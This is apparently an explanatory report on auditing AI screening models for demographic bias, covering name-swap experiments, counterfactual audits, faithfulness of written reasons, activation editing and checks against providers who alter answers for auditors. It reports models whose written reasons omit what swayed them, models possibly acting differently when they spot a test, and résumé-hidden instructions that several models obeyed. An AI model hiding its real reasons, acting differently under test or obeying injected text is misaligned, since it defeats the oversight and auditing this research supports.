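### Models that recognise the test

An auditor must consider whether a model behaves differently because a request looks like a test. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one profile under four names, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list, and they described it that way in their own words 89% of the time. They also ranked all four candidates equal in every such group.

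The models may have given ties to hide a preference once they recognised the test, or because the applications were otherwise identical. The study can't separate these explanations because recognition and identical content always occurred together. The models also gave ties every time when the four candidates had names from one group and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and four candidates with the same qualifications arguably deserve them.

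The disguised groups were harder to recognize as tests, although how often the models recognized them depended on how the question was asked. When the models chose from the list of options, they labelled 70% of the disguised requests as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of similar requests that contained no demographic comparison. When they answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised requests, so the list had apparently prompted the label.

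The models' preference for the first candidate on the list was at least as large as any demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran estimated in the rankings. The effect of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that list position matters more than demographic group.

The researchers also found an error of their own that shows why the two sets of applications must match. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. But in that part of the study, the Black names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01.

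### What the null result leaves open

For these five models, the study rules out gaps as large as those in the aid experiment, both in ratings across all three domains and in hiring rankings. It does not show that language models treat groups equally in general. The study used synthetic profiles and changed only the names, so the models might still react to a dialect, a photograph or an explicit statement of race. Its instructions were also much shorter than those a real employer would probably use. Because the study allowed ties, it doesn't show what happens when software forces a model to rank equal candidates.

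The narrow yes-or-no result depends on only 12 résumés. A name can change the verdict only on a borderline résumé, and most of the 12 may have been clear approvals or refusals. Repeating them under more names measures these 12 more precisely but doesn't add any borderline résumés. The same slight preference could change more verdicts for an employer with hundreds of closely matched applicants.

### When a missing qualification changes nothing

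A test that changes names is more convincing if the auditor also makes a change that should affect the decision. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, did this with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They used Castleman and colleagues' method, removing required qualifications from a basic résumé or adding preferred ones. They sent each version 20 times to four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and compared six ways of asking for a judgement.

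Scores from 0 to 100 reflected these changes more reliably than yes-or-no verdicts did. For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the model shortlisted every version every time. Since removing required qualifications didn't change the verdict, getting the same verdict after changing the applicant's name would be little evidence of fairness.

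When asked about each qualification separately, all four models reliably found added qualifications, but the rate at which they noticed that a required one was missing ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The same score also meant different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's cut-off matched only about 78% of its verdicts. A deployer that switches models but keeps the old threshold could therefore change who gets through, even if both models rank the applicants alike.

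Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, and all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues infer that these two models were then more likely to choose the weaker candidate, but that doesn't necessarily follow, because the models could also declare a tie. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best in last place, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran's models had favoured the first place. Because the effect of order differed between the studies, an auditor can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. She can send every pair in both orders, and for a list of four she can run all 24 arrangements, as Roy and colleagues did.

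The researchers also gave each résumé 80 Indian names, some with surnames from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes and some with surnames from outside those groups. They found no statistically significant association between the type of surname and either scores or shortlisting. Individual scores could still differ widely. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 with the full résumé. Nadar is a surname from the disadvantaged group, but for another job Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the higher score to the applicant with a surname from that group.

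Roy and colleagues picked out these examples afterwards, and with so many comparisons, some large differences are likely to arise by chance. Such differences still matter to the applicant. At the cut-off of 73 that best matched GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts, one Pooja would pass and the other would not. Differences that cancel out on average show that the model is unreliable, not that it is biased against a group.

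The researchers also tested security by hiding instructions to the model inside a résumé. Without protection, three of the four models often followed these instructions. Warning the model and marking the candidate's text as untrusted made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro follow them much less often, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow them.

### Choosing which cases to send

Thousands of queries cost money, and a vendor may limit how many an outsider can send. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims for the same precision with fewer queries. The method uses real texts instead of altered pairs, and it measures a different gap. For each group, it estimates the chance that the model scores a random positive case, such as a hateful comment, above a random negative one, such as a harmless comment. The gap is the difference between the two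 estimates.

The auditor starts with a small, balanced sample and records the model's scores. She then trains two small stand-in models to roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The difference between the two gaps shows how uncertain she still is about the real model's gap. She finds the cases on which the stand-ins disagree most, sends those to the real model, and retrains the stand-ins with the new scores. As she repeats this, the difference between the two gaps shrinks.

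Hartmann and colleagues first tried the method on a hate-speech classifier into which they had deliberately built a gap of about 0.14. The method needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary balanced sampling needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. They then tested GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, on guessing people's occupations from short biographies of men and women. Here the method needed 340 queries against 1,748, about five times as many. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the saving was much smaller, with 148 queries against 212.

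The biographies are closer to what an auditor of hiring software would face, and their true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045. With an estimate that can be off by 0.02, an auditor may not be able to tell the smallest of these gaps from no gap. The method also did worse than simple sampling for the first 100 or so queries, probably because the small stand-ins resemble GPT-4.1-mini so little. In such cases, Hartmann and colleagues advise treating the range as a working guide that isn't guaranteed to contain the true gap.

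The method also needs scores and known correct answers. The correct occupation for a biography is known, but an employer doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing time, which is a problem for the small independent auditors the method is meant to help.

### Auditing a single decision

McNemar's test gives a result for a whole set of applications. A rejected applicant wants to know about her own. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to re-score each real case after neutralising the suspect features. These are protected characteristics, such as sex, race and age, and close substitutes for them. The auditor sets them to the values of the advantaged group and leaves the qualifications alone. If s(x) is the original score and s(x′) the new one, the shift is

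Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

A negative shift means the suspect features lowered the score. If s(x) and s(x′) fall on opposite sides of the threshold, those features changed the decision.

Barach tested this on a model he had trained on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a job offer. When he neutralised sex, race and age for one rejected person, the score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, which was enough for acceptance. The suspect features changed 8% of the 14,653 decisions, but only about 130 decisions (0.9% of the total) were rejections that would otherwise have been acceptances.

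Barach emphasises how much reviewing time this could save. If reviewers check the 5% of cases with the largest shifts, they find 55% of the wrongly rejected people, compared with 6% if they choose cases by group membership. But an auditor who has re-scored every case already knows which rejections changed, so she could send those 130 files straight to a reviewer without ranking the rest by the size of the shift.

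The explanations of the shifts are less exact than the shifts themselves. For the person who scored 28.1, the software attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These add up to about 21.5 points, but the actual shift was about 38. Barach computes the shift with the real model but breaks it down with a simpler one, which leaves much of the shift unexplained.

Neutralising the features also leaves much of the gap between groups. When Barach reversed every verdict that had changed, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. He attributes the remaining gap to features he had classed as merit, such as education and working hours, which are related to sex and race. He found the same limit with COMPAS, a set of criminal risk assessments, where the ratio for African American defendants rose from 0.645 to 0.703.

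Barach built the models he audited, so his figures don't show how large the gaps are in commercial software. The method also depends on a list of suspect features. An auditor can change the field for sex in a census record, but in a job application the same information may be spread over a women's football club, a career break and the wording of a cover letter.

### Does changing a name isolate race?

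A name may suggest a family's income, education or country of origin as well as race, so a model that marks down applicants with Black-sounding names might be reacting to presumed poverty. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from these associations.

Researchers can use many names for each group and check whether the result depends on a few of them. Gaebler and colleagues found that particular names had only small effects beyond the group they signalled, and leaving out any one name barely changed Vohra and Ravikiran's results. This rules out one odd name as the cause of the finding, but class could still explain it, because all the names chosen for a group may suggest a similar background. To separate race from class, an auditor would have to vary them independently, for example by giving Black-sounding and White-sounding names to applicants from both rich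 and poor neighbourhoods.

For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need to know what a name suggested to the model. If changing only the name changes the verdict, the model is using something that has nothing to do with the job, and the employer has a fault to correct. What the name suggested matters more when someone claims that the cause was race specifically, or when a vendor wants to know what to fix.

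The objection applies more strongly to a finding of no difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of signal affected both the size and the direction of the measured bias. An audit that varies only names and finds no bias may therefore miss one that appears when the applicant writes in a dialect or mentions a club. Using several signals reduces this risk, but an auditor can only vary the ones she thinks of. Methods that search for unstated biases try to find the others.

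Gaebler and colleagues give the clearest example of the limit of these tests. A system that deletes every name and pronoun before the model sees the application would pass any test that changes only names and pronouns, because the model would receive two identical versions. Yet when the researchers removed these details from the Texas applications, the gaps between groups in GPT-3.5's verdicts hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict the applicants' race and sex from what was left.

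## Does asking the model for its reasons solve the problem?

An auditor who sends altered applications can test only the details she thinks of changing. Asking a language model to explain each verdict seems simpler, but an explanation can match everything in an applicant's file and still omit the detail that changed the verdict. An explanation is *faithful* if the factors it gives are the ones that produced the verdict, and different kinds of explanation need different tests of faithfulness.

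### Where explanations come from

A deployer can instruct a language model to write its reasons, which the model generates like any other text, a word or part of a word at a time. Reasoning written before the answer is called *chain of thought*. It can influence the verdict because the model processes it before answering, but it may omit other influences. Written reasons are faithful if the verdict depends on the factors they mention and doesn't change when someone alters a factor they leave out.

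Software can also compute an explanation after a decision by changing the case and recording how the model's output changes. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by doubling their income and subtracting three times their debts, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of 42,000 and debts of 10,000 scores 84 − 30 = 54.

A *feature attribution* divides the difference between her score and a comparison score among the facts in her file. A typical applicant with an income of 50,000 and debts of 8,000 scores 76. Of the 22-point difference, income accounts for 16 points and debt for 6. The attribution depends on the comparison. If she were compared with someone who had the same income as her but debts of 4,000, debt would account for the whole difference. Most models aren't simple sums, and the common methods approximate them. LIME fits a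 simple model to the real one's behaviour on similar cases, and SHAP averages each fact's effect over the different orders in which the facts could change. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods use only inputs and outputs.

A *counterfactual* explanation gives a change that would have reversed the verdict, such as "with 3,000 more income you would have been approved". This is true here because an income of 45,000 gives a score of 60. Paying off 2,000 of debt would have the same effect. An auditor can confirm both by submitting the changed applications. But a true counterfactual can hide discrimination. Suppose a second applicant earns 45,000, has the same debts, and loses 6 points because of her religion. She also scores 54, and 3,000 more income would also get her approved. A different religion would too, but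 the lender chooses which change to mention in the letter.

The model's internal computation is another source of evidence. As a language model processes a résumé, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the applicant's sex, from those numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* splits the numbers into many features that people can try to name. Finding the applicant's sex in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. To test whether it did, an auditor needs white-box access to change that part of the activations and see whether the verdict changes.

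### A search for influences that the reasons omit

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes an automated search for details that change a model's verdicts but rarely appear in its chain of thought. The search needs only black-box access to the model, and nobody has to list suspect details in advance.

Software first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests details that might sway a biased reader, such as the applicant's name or tone. It isn't given the tested model's verdicts, so it can't fit its suggestions to the results. It also describes how to add each detail to an application or remove it. A second model writes one version with the detail and one without, and a third discards suggestions whose versions differ in other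 ways too. This check removed 42% of the suggestions.

The researchers then collect the tested model's reasoning on unaltered applications and drop any detail it cites more than 30% of the time. For each remaining detail, they send both versions of about 200 applications and apply McNemar's test to the pairs whose verdicts differ. They require stronger evidence for each detail when they test more of them. They double the number of applications at every stage, and stop early if the evidence is already strong or a significant result has become very unlikely. At each stage, another language model reads the reasoning in the pairs whose verdicts differ, and the researchers also drop the detail if more than 30% of that reasoning cites it.

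The 30% threshold allows for mistakes by the model that looks for citations. In a check on 100 samples, that model agreed with two human readers 84% of the time, and it mostly erred by reporting citations that the readers didn't see. The exact threshold makes little difference, because only about 8% of details had citation rates between 20% and 40% in the flipped pairs. A detail with a citation rate of 29% would count as omitted, so the search finds influences that the reasons seldom mention as well as ones they never mention.

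Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in verdicts that a detail causes, whether or not the shift is unfair. For example, fluent Spanish might be a good reason to hire someone for one job but irrelevant to another. They treat each result as something for an auditor to investigate, not as a finding of discrimination.

### What the reasons left out

The researchers tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models reasoned step by step about 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table gives some of the results.

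| Task and model | Version the model favoured | Increase in approvals (percentage points) | Flipped cases in which the reasoning cited the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal language | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female name and pronouns | 4.3 | 10.9% |
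| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the religion test, the two versions of an application differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair where the decision flipped, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in Claude's reasoning for one version, but was outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in its reasoning for the other.

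Two versions of an application from the ethnicity test show why reading one explanation isn't enough. The applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model's reasoning was that this income was implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent, and it refused the application. When the application described him as African American, the reasoning was that the same income was strong, and the model approved it. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations could easily have found it sensible.

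Effects of sex and of race or ethnicity appeared in all three tasks and always favoured women and minority applicants. The average shift across all 52 findings was 3.4 percentage points. A third of the published confidence intervals include zero, probably because the researchers calculated them with a formula for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing.

The reasoning did mention some much larger influences. In one test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the job's city raised hiring approvals by 20 points, and the reasoning cited location in every flipped case. In another, good English raised approvals by 21.5 points, and 79% of responses cited it. The search is designed to exclude influences that the reasoning mentions, so its results show what the reasons omit, not how complete they are overall.

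Low citation rates also somewhat overstate how often the reasoning leaves out a real influence. Each model judged each version once, at a setting that lets its answers vary, so some verdicts flipped by chance. Suppose 300 pairs flip, 200 in favour of the minority religion and 100 against. Chance could account for about 100 in each direction, which leaves 100 that the sentence on religion caused. In the other 200, reasoning that doesn't mention religion is accurate. Suppose also that the reasoning cites religion in 12.4% of the 300 pairs, or 37. Even if all 37 are among the 100 that religion caused, the reasoning omits religion in the other 63.

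To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply particular biases. The search found 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly did not flag any of the 40 they had told it to state openly. But in five runs of the loan task on Gemma 3 12B, the search found an effect of sex every time and an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. One run that doesn't report a detail is therefore weak evidence that the detail has no effect.

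### Realistic instructions and edited models

The hiring résumés came from an earlier study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which looked for the effects of race and sex by hand. Karvonen and Marks gave each résumé names that signalled different races or sexes and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every request included one of four instructions against discrimination. With short instructions and no details about the employer, the gaps between groups nearly disappeared.

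Karvonen and Marks then added information that a real employer might supply, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across the study's settings, the gaps reached about 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

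Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the measurable gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the instructions also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although that test used an older Claude model instead of Claude 4 Sonnet.

The acceptance rate may be part of the explanation. With the short instructions, the four open-weight models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so a name could change the outcome only for the few close to rejection. With the realistic instructions, they accepted between 40% and 83%, which probably put more candidates near the borderline.

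The written reasons did not reveal the gaps. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in them, either by searching for keywords or by having GPT-4o read them. They also found no acknowledgement of either in 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had reversed its decision when the name changed. In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same military and government career. Claude called her skills transferable and recommended an interview, but rejected him partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

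Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal computation of the four open-weight models. They first ran each model on a separate set of invented cases that signalled race or sex, and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two group averages, after scaling, gives a direction *u* in the activations that tracks race or sex. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint *b* between the groups along that direction:

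v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here *v* stands for the original activations and v · u for their position along *u*. If one group averages 2 and the other 4, the midpoint is 3, so an applicant at 3.8 moves to 3. The researchers made this change at every layer and every position in the text.

The edit typically reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked on résumés that signalled race only through an alumni group at a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other cues. Changing the representation of race changed the verdicts, which is better evidence of what influenced them than anything the models wrote.

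The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B accepted 67.0% of candidates after the edit, up from 53.5%. Correcting bias can't easily explain a rise this large, though Karvonen and Marks mainly attribute such changes to it. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size entirely by accepting more of the disadvantaged group would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. A deployer would therefore have to check again whether the edited model picks good candidates. The method removes only the influences that someone has looked for, and this study looked only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women.

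### Why did a later audit find no gap?

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference between groups. Their yes-or-no hiring test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a percentage point, so it had enough data to detect shifts of 3 to 5 points, like those Arcuschin and colleagues reported, if its cases had contained them. The studies differed in several other ways.

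| | Arcuschin and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven from 2025 | Five newer ones |
| Instructions | An expert role and a request for step-by-step reasoning, with Meta's details in hiring | Two or three sentences and a request for a number only |
| Cases | Between 1,336 and 2,500 per task | 12 invented profiles per domain |
| Details changed | Names, pronouns, stated religion or ethnicity, language and others | Names only |
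| Choice of comparisons | Dozens of suggestions from a language model | 36 planned in advance |

Developers may have reduced these effects in newer models, but the comparison can't establish this because so much else changed. The instructions could also explain the difference. Karvonen and Marks found almost no gap with short instructions and a large gap when the instructions included an employer's details. Vohra and Ravikiran's instructions were even shorter.

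The lack of reasoning is a less likely cause. Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning off where they could, but when they turned it on for two models, the small gap in ratings shrank. Karvonen and Marks also found that reasoning reduced the gap in one setting. If reasoning generally has this effect, turning it off should have made a gap easier to find.

The cases may explain more of the difference, because few of Vohra and Ravikiran's 12 profiles may have been borderline, while a set of 1,336 résumés probably includes many that are. A sentence that states someone's religion is also a stronger signal than a name, but that can't explain the whole difference, because Arcuschin and colleagues also found effects from names.

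Arcuschin and colleagues' figures may also be somewhat too high. When researchers test many details and report only the significant ones, the reported effects are more likely to be overestimates. They call their figures lower bounds because their strict tests miss borderline effects, which is a good reason to think they undercounted the biases, but not that they underestimated the size of those they found. They later had the altered résumés for four of the flagged details rewritten three times, and tested them on Gemma 3 12B with its random variation turned off. The effects were all in the same direction but ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points.

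An auditor could separate these explanations by running the newer models on the older résumés, first with the short instructions and then with the employer's details added. If a gap appeared only with the added details, newer models alone couldn't explain the null result.

### Can chain of thought be used for monitoring?

Some researchers propose monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), which supports this approach for tasks so hard that a model can't do them without writing out its reasoning. Screening a résumé is not that hard, since the same models can answer yes or no immediately. Karvonen and Marks suggest that in easier tasks like this, the text may only rationalise the decision.

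Models trained to reason aren't clearly better at reporting what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025) planted hints in questions, such as a professor's supposed answer, and reasoning models reported the hint's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues tested influences that hadn't been planted, comparing QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. On the loan task, each model's reasoning cited about 97% of the statistically significant influences and left out three. A conspicuous hint may be easier for a model to report than the effect of an applicant's name.

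Openness also varies between models. One detail related to race appeared in the reasoning of 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's responses sometimes included an applicant's background along with a statement that it was irrelevant to the loan. Arcuschin and colleagues count dismissing a detail as citing it, so their search would miss a model that favoured one race but called race irrelevant every time.

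Asking the model afterward what would have changed its decision is no more reliable. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Mayne and colleagues (2025) in which language models could not reliably describe the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions. An auditor who wants to know whether a change to an application would reverse the decision should make the change and run the model again.

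### What reasons are still good for

Written reasons can be useful even when they are unfaithful, because they contain claims that someone can check. If an insurer's model returns only "reject", the policyholder doesn't know what to dispute. If it adds that she had no prior authorisation for the treatment, she can send the authorisation letter. The janitor in the loan example could have sent payslips to answer the suspicion of fraud. Both could correct a factual mistake without knowing whether it caused the refusal. But if the reason was only a rationalisation, the model may refuse them again and give a different reason.

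An auditor can also compare reasons across cases. If a lender refuses an applicant because her credit score is 567, the auditor can check whether the lender approved others with similar scores and finances. If military experience counts against Todd Baker but not against Tamika Williams, the stated standard is inconsistent, whatever the model's internal computation was. The auditor needs many explanations to find such inconsistencies, because each explanation looks reasonable by itself.

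Roy and colleagues audited hiring models by checking whether their assessments and reasons agreed with the résumé, the screening rules and the permissions in force. They did not claim to test whether the reasons matched the models' internal computation. Decisions and justifications often diverged. Some unauthorised instructions, either given by users or hidden in résumés, made the decision, the list of qualifications and the stated reasons inconsistent with each other. Sometimes the decision itself did not change, so an auditor who compared only decisions would have missed the inconsistency.

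They also recommend recording exceptions separately from evidence. If an administrator waives a degree requirement, the record should show that she waived it, not that the candidate has a degree. Otherwise a later reviewer could mistake an authorised exception for a model error, or believe that the candidate has a degree.

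## What access does an auditor need, and can the answers be trusted?

The audits described so far relied on different kinds of access. Bommasani and colleagues used pymetrics's stored records, Gaebler and colleagues sent altered applications to a model, and Karvonen and Marks changed a model's activations. An auditor negotiating with an insurer needs to know which questions each kind of access can answer. She also needs a way to check that she receives the same answers as the insurer's policyholders.

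### Five kinds of access to a claims model

Suppose an insurer's model reads a bill and returns "pay" or "reject".

| Access | A question the auditor can answer | A question that remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Did the model reject older policyholders' bills more often last year? | Would it have paid the same bill for a younger person? |
| Black-box queries | Does changing only the policyholder's age change the verdict? | How close was a rejected bill to the threshold? |
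| Scores or probabilities | How many more bills would the insurer pay at a lower threshold? | What inside the model lowers the score? |
| Weights | Does the verdict change when she edits the model's internal representation of age? | Why did the developers choose these training cases? |
| Documents about training and deployment | Whose past decisions did the developers use as correct answers, and does a person review rejections? | What will the model do with a particular bill? |

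In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term *outside-the-box access* for access to information beyond the model itself, such as source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor may need it even if she has the weights, because the weights don't show how the developers chose their data.

Documents can't replace access to the finished model either. Cen and Alur explain that two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, because the result also depends on the settings and the starting weights. But documents can reveal a questionable design choice early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional posts. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier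 audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or drop the weighting.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and she chooses them partly by guesswork, so she can easily miss a rare failure. If she has the weights, she can calculate *gradients*, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output, and use them to search for failures. Black-box access also keeps her from testing components separately. If a fraud filter runs before the claims model and either can reject a bill, she can't tell which one did. When she finds a fault, she can show the developer which bills went wrong but can't tell them what to repair.

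Much of the cited research concerns models that process images or text, where the range of inputs is enormous. A claims classifier that reads 20 fields is easier to search, although even 20 yes-or-no fields allow about a million combinations.

Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, because only the finished model shows how the system behaves. They compare such an audit to crash-testing a car. Having the weights is like being able to inspect every part as well. They accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of US law takes intent into account.

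The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that queries are not sufficient for every audit and that information about how developers built the system can be useful. They differ on how much more an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, partly because nobody can tailor a standard audit to every system. Casper and colleagues want both weights and documents for any audit meant to be rigorous.

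For the claims model, the access an auditor needs depends on the question. Queries on a realistic sample of bills are enough to measure a gap in rejection rates between age groups, but finding its cause would probably require the training data or the weights. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had. Without that statement, the public might trust a clean result from a few hundred queries as much as one from a full inspection.

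### Comparing two sources of answers

Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, although they later list protection against manipulation as an open concern. Their guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system that the public gets. A provider (the vendor or deployer that answers the auditor's queries) may give her different answers from those it gives the public, and this is hard to notice from a verdict alone. The answers can also differ without intent to deceive, for example because the vendor has updated only one copy of the model or because a language model behaves differently when it detects a test.

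*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues) shows that an auditor who relies only on the provider's audit interface can't detect altered answers that meet the fairness standard. Sending more queries doesn't help, because all the answers come from the same source. The paper proposes checking the interface against a second source that the provider doesn't control. It cites a comparison made during the 2024 European Parliament elections, which found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one.

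An auditor of an insurer could use decision letters as the second source. She would ask policyholders for their bills and letters, send the same bills through the audit interface, and count how often its decisions differed from those in the letters. If she could reproduce every bill exactly and no person had changed a decision before the letter went out, a single mismatch would show that the audited system was not the one that had decided the claims.

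Some honest answers will appear not to match. Suppose the auditor knows from an independent check that 5% of comparisons with an honest insurer fail because of scanning errors and similar problems. In 200 comparisons, she would expect about 10 mismatches from an honest insurer. Fewer than one in 20 such audits would produce 16 or more by chance, so she investigates if she finds at least 16. If the insurer had altered 10% of its answers, she would expect 28 mismatches and would almost certainly notice. If it had altered 3%, she would notice a little under half the time.

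The 5% figure must not come from the insurer, which could make 28 mismatches look normal by telling the auditor that 14% of honest comparisons fail. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare this requirement to the rule that a company can't influence its own financial auditor.

The test used census data and a simulated provider whose real model had an impact ratio of only 0.24 for women. The auditor inferred sex from first names, which was right 94.2% of the time. When she used 127 of her 750 queries for cross-checks, she had a 70% chance of detecting the smallest amount of alteration that would have let the provider pass. With about 340 cross-checks, the chance rose to 100%, but the margin of error for her fairness measurement was then 57%, so she would have learned very little about the size of the gap.

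A mismatch isn't proof of dishonesty, and wrongly accusing a provider can do serious damage. *KBF* (2026), which compares resold language model services with the developer's official one, treats the rate of false accusations as its main safety measure. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that several such tests use only one configuration of the official model as their reference. An honest provider that has changed its configuration can therefore appear to have substituted another model. If a hiring software vendor says its product runs on a particular language model, an auditor has to ask about such changes before accusing the vendor of lying.

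### Checking answers against prior knowledge

Without a second source, an auditor can still compare the provider's answers with what she already knows about the task. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who has a private set of cases with known correct answers. She estimates how many mistakes an honest model would make, perhaps from the error rate of the best available models, and checks whether the provider's answers contain more. If the best claims models get 5% of bills wrong, she expects about 25 errors in 500 bills, and 60 would make her suspicious. She has to keep the cases private, because the check gives no protection once the provider knows them.

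The method works best when the right answers are clear. The researchers simulated audits with 100 to 5,000 queries and measured the largest gap between groups that could go undetected. For judging whether a person in a photo was smiling, that gap fell to zero as the number of queries grew. For another photo task and for predicting employment from census data, a gap could go undetected even in large audits. Different models' answers about who is smiling agree closely, so an auditor can set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, honest models make more mistakes, and the auditor has to allow for them.

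Bills that a policy plainly covers would therefore suit this check much better than job applications. An honest provider could also fail the check if its model is inaccurate, since the researchers assume that an honest provider's model is reasonably accurate. The insurer would need to explain a failure whether the cause was dishonesty or inaccuracy.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies a different form of prior knowledge. The auditor trains a detector of dishonest answers on about 1,050 models, then tests it on 240 new ones. Each model in this case study is a simple classifier with five inputs. An auditor of real claims software would rarely have a thousand comparable models to learn from.

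### How likely are secret checks to find an alteration?

An auditor can also hide a few checks among her ordinary queries. These are cases for which she already has the provider's real answer, such as bills from policyholders who have shown her their letters. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance that at least one check exposes an alteration as

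1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of answers, m the number altered and k the number of secret checks. The provider might recognise some checks and answer them honestly, so q is the chance that a check looks like any other query. Each check has a probability of qm/n of exposing an alteration. All k checks miss with probability (1 − qm/n)^k, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of detection.

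Suppose the auditor sends 400 queries, including 20 checks that the provider can't recognise (q = 1).

| Altered answers | Chance per check | Chance that at least one of 20 checks finds an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5% |
| 40 | 10% | 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% |

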